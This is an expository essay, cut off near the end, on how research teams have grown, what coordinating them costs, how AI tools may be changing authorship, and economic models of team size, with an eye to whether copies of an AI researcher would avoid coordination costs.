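# The growth of research teams, the cost of coordinating them, and whether AI researchers could avoid it

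## The question and the terms it uses

A research team is a group of people who work on one scientific or technical problem and need each other's work to finish it. Scientific papers and patents increasingly come from such teams, and the teams have grown. Team members have to explain things to one another, agree on what they are doing, wait for each other and combine their separate results, which leaves less time for the research itself. Scholars of collaboration call this coordination cost. The question is whether it has slowed science down, and whether AI researchers, run as many copies of one program, would avoid it or still incur most of it.

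### How to count a team

*The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), from the US National Academies, defines team science as collaborative, interdependent research by more than one person. It counts anyone who works toward the team's shared goal as a member and explicitly includes technicians, students and support staff, so a nurse who draws blood for a hospital trial is part of the trial's team.

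Nobody keeps a register of such people, but millions of papers going back many decades list their authors, and patents list their inventors. Team size therefore nearly always means the number of authors on a paper or inventors on a patent, though a few studies count the members of a laboratory instead.

Rules partly determine who belongs on an author list. In *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the ICMJE, a committee of medical journal editors, recommends that every author meet four conditions: contributing substantially to the design of the work or to its data, helping to draft or critically review the text, approving the final version, and agreeing to be accountable for the whole. Someone who only raised the money, supervised the group in a general way or edited the writing belongs in the acknowledgements.

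Authorship practice departs from the rules, and counting authors can overstate collaboration or miss it. Melin and Persson (1996), in *Studying Research Collaboration Using Co-authorships*, mention research leaders who demand a place on papers they did not work on, which makes a team look larger than it was. They also mention collaborations that end in a patent, a closer acquaintance or nothing at all, and so leave no author list to count. They still accept co-authorship as a "rough indicator", because scientists want priority for their findings and so usually publish significant collaborations jointly. *What is Research Collaboration?* is slightly more cautious, calling co-authorship only a partial indicator. Ponomariov and Boardman, in *What is co-authorship?*, say that analysts keep using it "despite knowing better" because the data are so easy to get.

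A steady error in author counts has little effect on the trend, so if one name in twenty was unearned in 1960 and one in twenty is unearned now, the measured growth rate is still correct. But changes in who gets credited as an author can distort it. A technician whom a 1960 paper thanked in a footnote may be a co-author today, which raises the count even though the same people did the same work. The National Academies nonetheless take the continuing rise in author numbers to mean that teams are growing.

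Author lists also leave out AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors not to list chatbots, reasoning that they cannot take responsibility for the accuracy of the work. A paper that three people produced using a hundred AI systems therefore has a team size of three.

### Five kinds of coordination cost

The National Academies distinguish taskwork, such as designing an experiment, collecting data or running the statistics, from teamwork, the interactions among members that make the collaboration function. Coordination cost is roughly the time, effort or quality that a project loses to teamwork because several workers must share knowledge, divide tasks, wait for each other and combine results.

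To see how the kinds differ, suppose five people in one laboratory want to know whether a soil bacterium can break down a common plastic softener. The head of the laboratory had the idea and raised the money. A microbiologist chooses the strains, a doctoral student tends the flasks daily, a chemist measures how much softener is left in each, and a statistician works out whether the decline is real.

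A chemist knows that her instrument is unreliable below a certain concentration, but the statistician on her team does not and treats the low readings as data. Either she spends an afternoon explaining the instrument to him, or he reports a decline that is only noise. Transferring knowledge takes time, and the quality of the work suffers when the transfer fails. Writing everything down beforehand would not solve the problem, because the chemist cannot tell which of the many things she takes for granted are new to the statistician. Distance makes the problem worse. *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010) lists less common ground and more misunderstandings among the effects of distance.

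The five also want different things. The microbiologist wants to publish at once, before a rival laboratory does. The chemist wants another six months to identify what the softener turns into, and the student needs to be first author for his thesis. They need three meetings to agree on goals and credit, since the ICMJE leaves the order of names to the authors, and the compromise may be a worse paper than either the quick or the thorough version. A laboratory head can end such a dispute early, but partners in separate institutions have no common head. Mors et al., writing about dispersed teams of scientists, list failure to align incentives across organisations as one thing that can impede a collaboration.

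Scheduling and waiting are the most visible coordination cost. The chemist serves two other projects and runs this one's samples on Thursdays, so a batch that the student finishes on a Friday sits for six days. The statistician, who was ready on Monday, starts other work and later needs a morning to refamiliarize himself with the project. Waiting is a coordination cost only when one worker is waiting for another. The bacteria take three weeks to grow, but a researcher working alone would wait just as long for them.

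Then somebody has to combine the results. The student labelled the flasks by date, and the chemist numbered them in the order they went through the instrument. When they join the two tables, eleven rows fail to match and two samples may have been swapped. Each table was fine by itself, and people find errors like these only when they combine the results. That often happens late in a project, and fixing the errors can mean repeating an experiment.

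Effort is duplicated when people do not know what their colleagues are doing, which Cummings lists as low task awareness. The student and the statistician each write a program to clean the instrument's output. The microbiologist spends two weeks on a strain that the chemist could have told her was useless, because the broth it grows in spoils the measurement. Deliberate repetition is different, because the time spent on it makes the results more reliable, as when the student reruns some of the measurements to check them.

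Reducing one of these costs can increase another. A weekly one-hour meeting would have prevented the second cleaning program, but it would take five working hours a week from the team of five. How the total cost changes with team size depends on how the team works. Five people form ten pairs and ten people form forty-five, so if every pair has to keep in touch, the number of contacts grows faster than the team. Fewer contacts are needed if a leader relays messages or if the work is divided so that most pairs have nothing to discuss.

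Coordination can also contribute to the research. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, treat the division of responsibility and the transfer of knowledge as things a team does deliberately to get a result. The chemist's afternoon with the statistician might produce the idea that rescues the project. *What is Research Collaboration?* therefore asks policymakers to look at the costs of collaborating as closely as at the benefits.

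### AI agents and copies

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in response to text. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine and taking the outcome of each step into account when choosing the next. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, similarly defines agents as systems that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. On the softener project, an agent could search for earlier work and write, run and debug the cleaning program, but a person or a robot would still have to handle the flasks.

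A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, so its operator can run many instances, or copies, of it at once. Copies have the same training, and therefore the same general knowledge and habits, but each has a separate working memory, consisting of what it has read and written since its task began.

Copies of an AI researcher are in a similar position to five people with identical educations and identical lives who go into separate rooms at nine in the morning. At nine, none of them has anything to teach the others. By noon they have read different papers and made different decisions, and what one has found out reaches the rest only if that person writes it down and they read it. The copies differ mainly in that they read and write much faster.

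### The argument and where it can break

The optimistic view of AI organisations has an enthusiastic statement in an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *What fully automated firms will look like*. He thinks that people overlook the collective advantages of AIs, which come from their being digital: an owner can copy them, merge them and scale them up. Firms staffed by AIs alone, he claims, will coordinate at unprecedented speed. He has in mind future systems that can do basically anything a human can, and commercial firms more than laboratories. Carried over to science, and joined to a worry about large human teams, the view becomes an argument in four steps:

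1. Research teams have grown.
2. Larger teams pay more for coordination, and they may produce more cautious work.
3. Part of any slowdown in science is therefore organisational.
4. AI researchers that are copies of one model could avoid that part.

The word "organisational" matters because people, or machines, can in principle remove an organisational cause of slow progress, whereas better organisation will not restore the old pace if the problems have become harder. Suppose the softener project takes twelve months, three of which go on explaining, waiting and reconciling tables. A better arrangement of the staff could save up to three months. Suppose instead that the search takes twice as long as it did a generation ago because other laboratories have already found all the bacteria that are easy to grow. Rearranging the staff would not recover that time.

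The two explanations can also be connected. Harder problems may need more specialists, who in turn need more coordination. The lost months would then look like an organisational problem, even though the difficulty of the research caused them. Reorganising the five people would recover little time, because the project needs both a chemist and a statistician. A single worker who knew both subjects could still skip the afternoon of explanation, so AI researchers could save time that reorganising people would not.

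Each step could be wrong on its own. Author lists may have grown faster than teams did because norms about who gets listed as an author changed. Large teams may divide their work well enough that their members spend no larger a share of their time coordinating than members of small teams do.

The claim about caution needs its own evidence. James Evans, a sociologist who co-wrote a much-discussed 2019 paper that found smaller teams' work more disruptive, says in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that "big teams are almost always more conservative." Even if he is right, the caution might come from the kind of problem that needs a big team, such as an experiment at a particle collider, or from the size of the grant at risk. Neither is a coordination cost, and replacing the members with copies would not obviously change either.

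The difficulty of coordinating large teams can explain a slowdown in science only if science has actually slowed and the added work of coordination outweighs what the extra members contribute.

How much the copies could avoid depends largely on which coordination costs dominate. Copies with the same training don't need to teach one another their fields, and no thesis or promotion depends on the order of their names, so knowledge transfer and disputes over credit look like promising areas for reductions. Waiting for another copy's output and combining results look less promising, because each copy still has its own working memory. Duplicated effort could even get worse, since five instances with identical habits may well all start on the same idea.

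The claim about AI could be true even if the diagnosis of science is wrong, because AI copies that coordinate easily would speed up research whether or not human teams had ever slowed it. If large teams do hold science back but AI copies have about as much trouble coordinating, the remedy lies with whoever funds human research. Evans would have them fund many small, largely disconnected efforts, expecting most to fail.

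## How much research teams have grown

The growth of research teams is the best-documented claim in the argument. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. These averages come from the Web of Science, a database of journal articles that supplied 19.9 million papers from the sciences, the social sciences and the humanities. Average team size increased between the first and last five years of the data in 170 of the 171 subfields of science and engineering and in all 54 subfields of the social sciences.

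Expensive equipment explains only part of the growth in team size. Mathematicians need no laboratory, yet the share of their papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%, and their average paper went from 1.22 authors to 1.84. Social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000, when their average paper had about two authors. Average team size grew by 75% in psychology, which runs experiments, and by 17% in political science. The humanities were the exception, with single authors still writing more than 90% of papers. Teams of inventors also grew. Across 2.1 million US patents, the average number of inventors rose from 1.7 in 1975 to 2.3 in 2000.

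The trend continued in the 2010s. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (Alsudais, 2026) examined arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. The share of papers with a single author fell every year, from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024. Part of the fall occurred because computer scientists, who seldom write alone, post a growing share of the papers. Alsudais calculates that changes within fields account for about 62% of the decline between 2015 and 2025, and the changing mix of fields accounts for the rest.

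Alsudais also counted the articles in OpenAlex, an open database with much broader coverage, where the single-author share fell from 39.3% in 2015 to 20.9% in 2024. The share fell in both databases, but its level differs widely between them. arXiv's share in 2015 was no higher than OpenAlex's in 2024, so comparing those two figures would hide the decline.

### The citation advantage of teams

Team papers receive more citations than solo papers, and the gap has widened. In science and engineering, the average team paper received 1.7 times as many citations as the average solo paper in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. The ratio also rose for papers with exactly two authors, from 1.30 in the 1950s to 1.74 in the 1990s, so growth in team size does not explain the whole increase.

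The change was greatest among the most cited papers. In the 1950s, a solo author was more likely than a team to write a paper that nobody cited, but also more likely to write one of the most cited papers. By the end of the century, a team paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

Self-citation explains little of the teams' citation advantage, even though a larger team has more members who can cite the paper in their later work. Excluding every citation in which the citing and cited papers share an author lowers the advantage by roughly 5 to 10%. In medicine, for example, it drops from 3.10 times the solo average to 2.87.

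Teams' higher citation counts do not mean that a team achieves more than its members would have separately. By 2000 a team paper in science and engineering drew about twice the citations of a solo paper, but it had on average more than three times as many authors. If each of them had spent as much time on it as a solo author spends on a paper, they would have collected more citations in total by working alone. Author lists do not record hours, but each team member probably spent less time than that, since researchers divide their time among several projects. Teams may also take on different problems from the ones individuals choose, with more money. The citation advantage is therefore compatible with both high and low coordination costs.

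### What author lists inflate and what they miss

A few enormous author lists can distort the average number of authors per paper. Some particle physics papers list thousands of names. If 999 papers have three authors each and one has 3,000, the average is about six, even though all but one of the teams have three members. The share of papers with a single author avoids this problem, which is one reason to track it alongside the average.

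Large experiments can also make solo papers look more common than they are. Some papers list only the name of a collaboration, such as ATLAS, or one physicist who signs on behalf of the group, so a program that counts names records one author. Alsudais wrote a simple program to find these papers on arXiv and checked a sample by hand. These papers made up between 1.3% and 2.7% of those recorded as single-author in any year, and leaving them out changed the trend very little.

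Honorary authors and unlisted technicians distort the trend only if customs about credit have changed. Author lists lengthened at similar rates in fields that differ widely in how they order names, use postdoctoral researchers and depend on grants. To explain this growth, a change in who gets credit would have had to spread through nearly all of these fields in the same direction. That could happen, since hiring committees in most fields count publications, but changing customs alone seem unlikely to explain the trend.

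Author lists also leave out AI, so they may now reflect less and less of the work behind a paper. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, points out that machines can now do work that used to go to unlisted people.

### Solo papers since 2022

Matsui reports that the long decline of the solo paper stopped at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The data come from OpenAlex and cover more than 300 million works in 26 fields, including 126 million peer-reviewed papers. Matsui calculated the share of peer-reviewed papers with a single author for each month from January 2018 to December 2024, then fitted one straight line to the trend before the release and another to the trend after it, and subtracted the first slope from the second. The difference can be positive even if solo papers did not become more common. For example, if their share had been falling by one percentage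 point a year and then stayed level, the difference would be +1.

For all fields together, the difference is +1.72 percentage points a year (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.32). Much of that comes from changes in which journals OpenAlex covers. When Matsui kept only the 45,621 journals and conferences with papers in every year from 2018 to 2024, the difference shrank to +0.75. In those publications, the solo share fell by 1.18 points a year before the release and by 0.42 points a year after it.

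Year-by-year comparisons within fields show a similar pattern. The solo share dropped by 7.2 points between 2018 and 2022, including 2.9 in 2022. It then rose by 0.1 in 2023 and fell by 0.6 in 2024 and 0.3 in 2025. The decline nearly stopped, and the trend turned upward in 11 of the 26 fields, but "return" overstates the change because solo authors have not regained the share they lost.

Matsui compared each field's trend in 2018–2021 with its trend in 2022–2025. The largest changes were in engineering (+2.5 points a year) and business (+1.9), followed by mathematics, psychology, computer science and decision sciences (about +1.7). The trend hardly changed in chemistry and physics, and the decline became steeper in the arts and humanities. Matsui's explanation is that a language model can take over a coauthor's writing, programming or statistics but cannot run their instruments.

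Engineering fits that explanation less well than its top ranking suggests. Its change falls from +2.5 to +0.65 when the set of journals is held fixed, and individual engineers did not become more likely to publish a solo paper in a given year. Most of the increase must come from different engineers or different journals.

In most other fields the same people seem to have changed what they do. Matsui estimated the yearly probability that an active author publishes at least one paper alone, holding constant the mix of fields, career lengths, citation records and productivity. It fell by about 0.9 points a year before 2022, then stopped falling or began to rise. The shift was at least as large among authors with a long record of only coauthored papers, many of whom had never published alone. Their solo papers covered a narrower range of subjects but stayed close to those they had written about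 with coauthors. Solo papers in general leaned slightly further towards computational work. This pattern would be expected if people were now finishing alone part of what they used to do with others. If they had become interested in something new, they would have moved further from their old subjects.

Still, Matsui does not claim to have shown that AI caused the change, and there are several reasons for caution:

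- Most peer-reviewed papers that appeared in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT was available, so a break exactly at its release comes too early for them. Leaving out the months from November 2022 to June 2023 gives a similar estimate, +1.38, but the confidence interval then just includes zero.
- The pandemic had produced many papers with large teams, and some recovery of solo work was likely once it faded. Matsui answers that the fields with the deepest pandemic dips are not consistently the ones that recovered most. Chemistry dipped and did not recover, while mathematics recovered without having dipped.
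- OpenAlex changed its main data source at the end of 2021 and revised the way it tells authors apart in July 2023. Holding the set of journals fixed does not correct for changes in how it records papers within the same journal.
- Nobody observed who used AI. In all the arXiv fields that Matsui examined, papers with several authors contain at least as much machine-modified text as solo papers, so help with prose alone cannot explain why people would drop their coauthors.
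- The recovery is largest among preprints, and some of them may be low-quality papers that people produced cheaply with AI. Matsui did not measure quality.

### Why arXiv turned later

Alsudais also finds a reversal, but dates it to 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT. The counts for arXiv and for articles in OpenAlex are as follows.

| Year | Single-author share, arXiv | Single-author share, OpenAlex articles |
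|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14.9% | 31.8% |
| 2020 | 13.9% | 30.0% |
| 2021 | 13.2% | 25.5% |
| 2022 | 12.7% | 22.5% |
| 2023 | 12.0% | 22.4% |
| 2024 | 10.9% | 20.9% |
| 2025 | 11.2% | 23.0% |

In OpenAlex, the share fell by several percentage points a year until 2022 and barely changed in 2023, much as Matsui reports. arXiv shows no such slowdown, and the fall in 2024 was the steepest since 2019. Alsudais counted authors in both databases and the timing still differs, so the disagreement with Matsui comes more from the data than from the statistics.

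The mix of fields may explain part of the discrepancy, but not all of it. arXiv holds mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, while OpenAlex also covers medicine, engineering and the humanities. However, Matsui found a strong break in mathematics and computer science, even though the solo share on arXiv kept falling in both fields in 2023 and 2024. Matsui also found the largest recovery among preprints, a group that includes arXiv. The solo share may have changed differently on the other preprint servers in that group, such as SSRN and Research Square, or part of the early break may come from OpenAlex's record-keeping. Running Matsui's method on arXiv's records would help distinguish these possibilities.

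The later rise in the share of solo papers on arXiv is harder to dismiss. In the third quarter of 2026, 17.0% of new papers had one author, up from 11.1% a year earlier. By the first quarter of 2026, the share had already risen year on year in all eight of arXiv's subject categories, and the changing mix of subjects contributed almost nothing. Coauthors who join after the first version don't explain the rise either, since only 511 of the 435,268 solo papers on arXiv in April 2022 had gained an author four years later.

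Researchers posted more papers of both kinds in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, with multi-author papers up 17% and solo papers up 44%. If AI is behind the difference, the timing fits the newer tools that carry out whole analyses better than it fits the original ChatGPT, but Alsudais did not test any cause. These counts also don't measure the quality of the papers.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted at most two new papers a month from each submitter. Teams can get around this limit by spreading their papers across several members, so the share of solo papers could soon drop again without any change in how people work.

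### Smaller teams, narrower roles, or larger projects

Most papers still have several authors, and we can learn little about how AI affects them by counting solo papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, looked at papers with at least two authors in the PLOS and Nature families of journals. They scored each paper by estimating, from word patterns, how much of its text a language model had substantially modified. Then they paired each high-scoring paper with a low-scoring one from the same journal and discipline whose first and last authors had similar records. In the PLOS journals, the high-scoring papers had 5.81 authors on average and the low-scoring ones 6.07. The gap was about the same in the Nature journals, 8.50 against 8.76, but there were far fewer pairs, so it could be due to chance.

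A difference of a quarter of an author is small, and AI may not be the cause. Weak English or professional editing can also raise the score, and either might be more common in certain kinds of teams. But the design would also miss the clearest cases of AI replacing a colleague, in which a researcher who would once have had one coauthor writes alone, because the sample excludes single-author papers. Zhang and colleagues therefore cannot confirm or refute Matsui's result.

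They also found that larger teams' citation advantage in the first year after publication was slightly smaller among papers with higher scores. They suggest that AI helps small teams with writing and communication work that large teams can divide among their members.

The work inside a team may also change while the number of authors stays the same. Many journals now print a statement of who did what, using CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles such as conceiving the study, writing software, supervising and raising money. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, analysed these statements in 137,120 papers with more than one author. The average author reported 4.78 roles in 2022 and 4.56 in 2025. Most of the drop came from coauthors sharing fewer roles with one another, and only a little from papers reporting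 fewer distinct roles.

Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, found much the same in 117,211 papers from the journal PLOS ONE. After the release of ChatGPT, fewer people took part in each task than expected from the earlier trend, especially in conceiving the study, carrying it out and writing it up. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had never published together. Teams in which everybody had already worked with everybody else changed much less, perhaps because their habits were settled. The two studies confirm each other less than they seem to, because about 94% of the papers that Zheng and colleagues analysed also come from PLOS journals.

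The effect on coordination is unclear. In the softener project, the student might now write the analysis program with an AI system instead of with the statistician. The student and the statistician would have less to agree on during the writing, but the statistician would know less about the program when they combined the results. Zheng and colleagues mention both lower coordination costs and more capable individuals as possible reasons for the narrower roles. Contribution statements cannot distinguish between these reasons, because they record the work authors report, not the time spent explaining or waiting.

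Zheng and colleagues also found that researchers whose papers showed the strongest signs of AI writing had moderately more collaborators after 2022 than similar researchers whose papers showed few signs. This can be consistent with the smaller teams in Zhang's sample, because the researchers with more collaborators also published more papers. Somebody who writes six papers a year with four coauthors each can work with more people than somebody who writes three papers with five coauthors each.

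The evidence for larger teams comes from grant applications. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, studied successful and unsuccessful proposals to a large international funding agency. They identified which proposals involved AI and what the AI was for, then linked this to budgets, team structure and later publications. Zhang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that AI-related resources are moving towards larger research teams.

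Different samples could explain much of this conflict. A researcher who uses a chatbot to finish a paper alone has no reason to apply for a grant to do it. A proposal that involves AI may be for training a model on thousands of medical images, which takes doctors, engineers and expensive computers. The proposals also describe planned teams, whereas author lists show who received credit at the end. AI could therefore make it easier to write a paper alone while also leading to large projects that did not exist before.

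Matsui allows for this and treats the solo share as evidence about only the smallest teams. Matsui also tracked the average number of authors per paper, which reflects both effects. In most fields, this average had long been rising but levelled off or began to fall after late 2022, although among preprints several fields show essentially no change.

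## Economic models of why teams grow and what limits them

Economists explain team size as a tradeoff between what one more member adds and the effort of coordinating that member with the rest. On this view, teams grow when extra members become more valuable or easier to coordinate. Author counts can't be used to distinguish these two causes, because both make author lists longer.

### Specialisation against coordination

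The standard model comes from *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1992). In this model, a product requires many different tasks and is finished only when all of them are done. The workers start out identical. In a team of n, each worker takes 1/n of the tasks and divides their time between learning those tasks and doing them.

Specialisation raises output because a worker who has learned a task can use the skill repeatedly. In the softener project, the chemist spends some weeks learning to run the instrument and then measures everybody's samples. If all five members measured their own samples, each would have to learn the instrument and would use it only a fifth as much. Output per member therefore rises with the size of the team. If coordination required no resources, the best team would include everyone in the market.

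Coordination is not free. Besides misunderstandings and pieces that do not fit together, Becker and Murphy count conflicts of interest, which generally grow with the team. A member who receives a smaller share of the reward has more reason to shirk, and one whose task is indispensable can hold out for a larger share. Net output per member is

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where H is the general knowledge that workers have, B is what each member produces before coordination, and C is the coordination cost per member. The best team size is the one at which

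Bₙ = Cₙ

The subscript stands for the change from making the team slightly larger. In words, a team should keep adding specialists until the next one would raise output per member by no more than it raises coordination cost per member.

Suppose that each member of a team of n produces B = 12√n and loses C = 2n to coordination. A team of four nets 24 − 8 = 16 per member, a team of nine nets 36 − 18 = 18, and a team of sixteen nets 48 − 32 = 16. Nine is the best size, and at that size half of what the members produce goes on coordination. If C is halved to n, the best size rises to 36, where each member produces 72 and loses 36. Net output per member has doubled, but coordination still takes half. The share stays constant whenever B and C are each proportional to a fixed power of n, the form Becker and Murphy use when they turn to economic growth. So a team that uses much of its output on coordination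 may be well organised, and making coordination easier may lead to larger teams instead of less time in meetings.

More knowledge also enlarges teams in this model, because it makes time spent learning a specialty more productive. Becker and Murphy give the example of medicine, where probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% in the United States by the time they wrote.

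A single person can avoid coordination by learning both jobs. An economist who also earns a law degree has less need to work with a lawyer, and Becker and Murphy note that a growing number of people hold both degrees. Fewer health economists are also doctors, because a medical degree takes a much larger investment. Whether a team or a single person is the better choice therefore depends on how much investment the extra training takes, as well as on how hard it is to coordinate.

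Becker and Murphy assume that real teams are close to the best size because teams of other sizes lose out to competitors. This assumption is less convincing for universities than for firms. Furman and Gaule (2013), in *A Review of Economic Perspectives on Collaboration in Science*, describe incentives that could make scientific teams too small or too large. Each author gets less credit as the number of authors grows, which discourages collaboration. But an extra coauthor may bring a paper enough attention to outweigh the lost credit, even if the science is no better. Funders also pay for collaboration directly. The European Union's research programmes made willingness to collaborate a condition of funding from 1984. Furman and Gaule found that nobody had yet established what return such incentives bring.

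### A forty-hour example

How fast the need for coordination grows with team size depends on who has to talk to whom. Suppose that each of n people works 40 hours a week and that every pair must meet for an hour every week. Each person then spends n − 1 hours in meetings, which leaves 41 − n hours for research, or n(41 − n) hours for the whole team.

A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, made this count famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Each link between two members takes two hours here, one for each person. The last column of the table shows a team in which one member coordinates and the others talk only to that person.

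| People | Total hours | Links between pairs | Productive hours, all pairs confer | Productive hours, one coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 180 | 192 |
| 10 | 400 | 45 | 310 | 382 |
| 20 | 800 | 190 | 420 | 762 |
| 21 | 840 | 210 | 420 | 800 |
| 30 | 1,200 | 435 | 330 | 1,142 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 780 | 40 | 1,522 |

When every pair of team members confers for an hour, the eleventh person brings 40 hours, spends ten of them talking and takes up an hour of each of the ten others' time, so the team gains 20 hours of work. The twenty-first person adds nothing, and everyone who joins after that reduces the total hours of work.

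With a coordinator, a team of twenty has only nineteen links, which take 38 hours a week. The coordinator still has 21 hours a week for research. In a team of forty-one the coordinator would have none, and a larger team would need a second coordinator. The arrangement assumes that an hour with the coordinator can replace nineteen hours with colleagues. On the softener project, the coordinator would have to understand the chemist's instrument and the statistician's methods well enough to know what each needs to hear from the other.

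Above all, the example leaves out the gain from specialisation, so in Becker and Murphy's terms B does not rise with n. Productive time per person falls with every new member, from 40 hours alone to 31 in a team of ten, so anyone maximising output per person would work alone. Suppose instead that an hour of research yields √n times as much in a team of n, because each person does fewer tasks and does them better. Output per member is then √n(41 − n), which is highest at fourteen people. Each of them spends 13 hours a week talking and still produces about two and a half times as much as a person working alone.

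The square root and the hour are both arbitrary. Few real teams need every pair to meet weekly, and some of the conversations would produce ideas. But even this simple calculation shows that no one can judge from lost hours alone whether a team is too big.

### The burden of knowledge

In Becker and Murphy's model, one person could do the whole job, but less well. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) explains why a modern inventor often can't do the whole job alone. Researchers have to learn what earlier researchers found before they can add to it, and as discoveries accumulate there is more to learn. They can study for longer or master a narrower part of the subject, in which case they need partners who know the rest.

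Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and may have been the only person in the world who did.

Jones's formal model represents the knowledge behind each area of technology as a circle with a circumference of 1. An inventor learns an arc of length b, called the inventor's breadth. The circle's depth, D, is the amount there is to know, and the cost of an education rises with b × D. People can put an idea into practice only if their arcs together cover the whole circle, so a team needs 1/b members, rounded up. Inventors with a breadth of 0.4 work in teams of three. If the depth doubles and they study no more than before, their breadth falls to 0.2 and they need teams of five.

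People in a growing economy also choose to study more, so their expertise narrows only if the depth of knowledge they need grows faster than the extra education can cover. Jones's evidence from US patents suggests that this happened between 1975 and the 1990s. Among inventors who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. The likelihood that an inventor working alone would switch fields from one patent to the next fell by about 6% per decade.

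Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.41, yet inventors in both fields started at about the same age. In 31 of 36 technological categories, the average age at first patent was 29. Jones explains this by career choice. If one field required more training for the same income, people would avoid it until those who remained earned enough to make up for the training. In the model, training therefore ends up equally long in every field, so people in fields with more to learn have to specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams.

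Galiani, Gálvez and Nachman (2023), in *Specialization Trends in Economics Research*, examined 24,273 economics articles from 1970 to 2016 and found that specialisation increased in theory and statistical methods, but not in applied work.

Jones's model assumes that teams form and operate without coordination costs. Innovation still gets harder, because people with narrower knowledge have fewer good ideas. Adding researchers keeps the economy growing but does not make it grow faster. (The model also lets researchers in the same specialty duplicate each other's work, which growth models often express as an exponent λ below 1.) Large teams and slower progress per researcher can therefore appear together even if the teams lose no time to coordination. Such research would speed up if learning were easier or if workers could master more of the circle.

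### What happened when Soviet mathematics came out

Cheaper communication and more expensive equipment could also explain Jones's trends, since both would enlarge teams and both arrived during the same decades. To distinguish among these causes, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, needed a case in which knowledge advanced suddenly in some fields and much less in others.

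They found it in the collapse of the Soviet Union. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but with few exceptions the government did not let them travel or publish abroad. After 1990 their work became widely available. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, and then learned from a Soviet colleague that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems.

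The Soviets had been much stronger in some subfields than in others. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), Agrawal and colleagues used a ranking of 33 subfields by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s. They compared the top three, which include Fourier analysis and partial differential equations, with the bottom three. The comparison covers 133,497 papers from 1970 to 2010 and excludes papers with a Soviet author.

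The average paper in the Soviet-rich subfields had 1.34 authors in the twenty years before 1990 and 1.78 in the twenty years after. In the Soviet-poor subfields, the average rose from 1.26 to 1.55. Teams grew in both groups, but by about 8% more where the new knowledge was greatest, or roughly one additional author for every eight papers. The gap between the groups had been stable for two decades before 1990.

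Other changes fit Jones's mechanism. Mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields began to cite more Soviet work. The average author also published on fewer topics over five years, a fall of 7% relative to the Soviet-poor subfields. When Agrawal and colleagues followed the same authors over time, the fall was only about 1%. Most of the narrowing must therefore have come from changes in who was publishing, which makes sense if people specialise early and seldom change afterwards.

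The main rival explanation is that Soviet mathematicians also emigrated, and the added competition for jobs might have led people to take on coauthors to keep up their number of papers. Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the newcomers became less productive, and some moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. To test this explanation, Agrawal and colleagues repeated the comparison in Japanese journals, because Japan had received the new mathematics but hardly any of the mathematicians. Teams in the Soviet-rich subfields grew by about 7% more there too. In the published version, they add that the effect was unrelated to the local number of Soviet scholars.

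This is good evidence that new knowledge can enlarge teams, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Comparing the top ten subfields with all the others reduces the estimate to about 4%, and when Agrawal and colleagues used the full ranking of 33 subfields, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. The main comparison rests on only six subfields, so one or two unusual ones could change the result a lot. The gap also took about eight years to become statistically significant. That delay is plausible if the effect depended on students who trained after 1990, but it also left more time for other causes to affect team size.

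Agrawal and colleagues calculate that the effect accounts for 24% of the growth of teams in the Soviet-rich subfields (8% out of 33%). They warn against applying the figure to other sciences, because mathematicians work in small teams with little equipment, and because researchers may absorb a gradual advance in knowledge more easily than a sudden one. They did not measure how much time the larger teams spent coordinating.

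### A forecast that AI will enlarge teams and then shrink them

In the working paper *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026), an economist at Stellenbosch University, argues that teams may grow at first, rather than shrink, if AI can take over the work of some specialists. The model concerns span of control, meaning how much work one leader can direct. A laboratory leader with a fixed amount of attention decides what to study and judges the results. Everything else is execution, such as running experiments, writing code or working out proofs. The leader can buy execution from people or, for tasks that software can do, from AI at a lower price.

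As AI improves, it has two opposite effects on the number of people in a laboratory. It makes execution cheaper, so the leader has the laboratory do more of it, but it also reduces the share that people do. The number of members is the volume of execution multiplied by that share. Fourie proves that this number can rise and then fall as AI improves, but can change direction only once.

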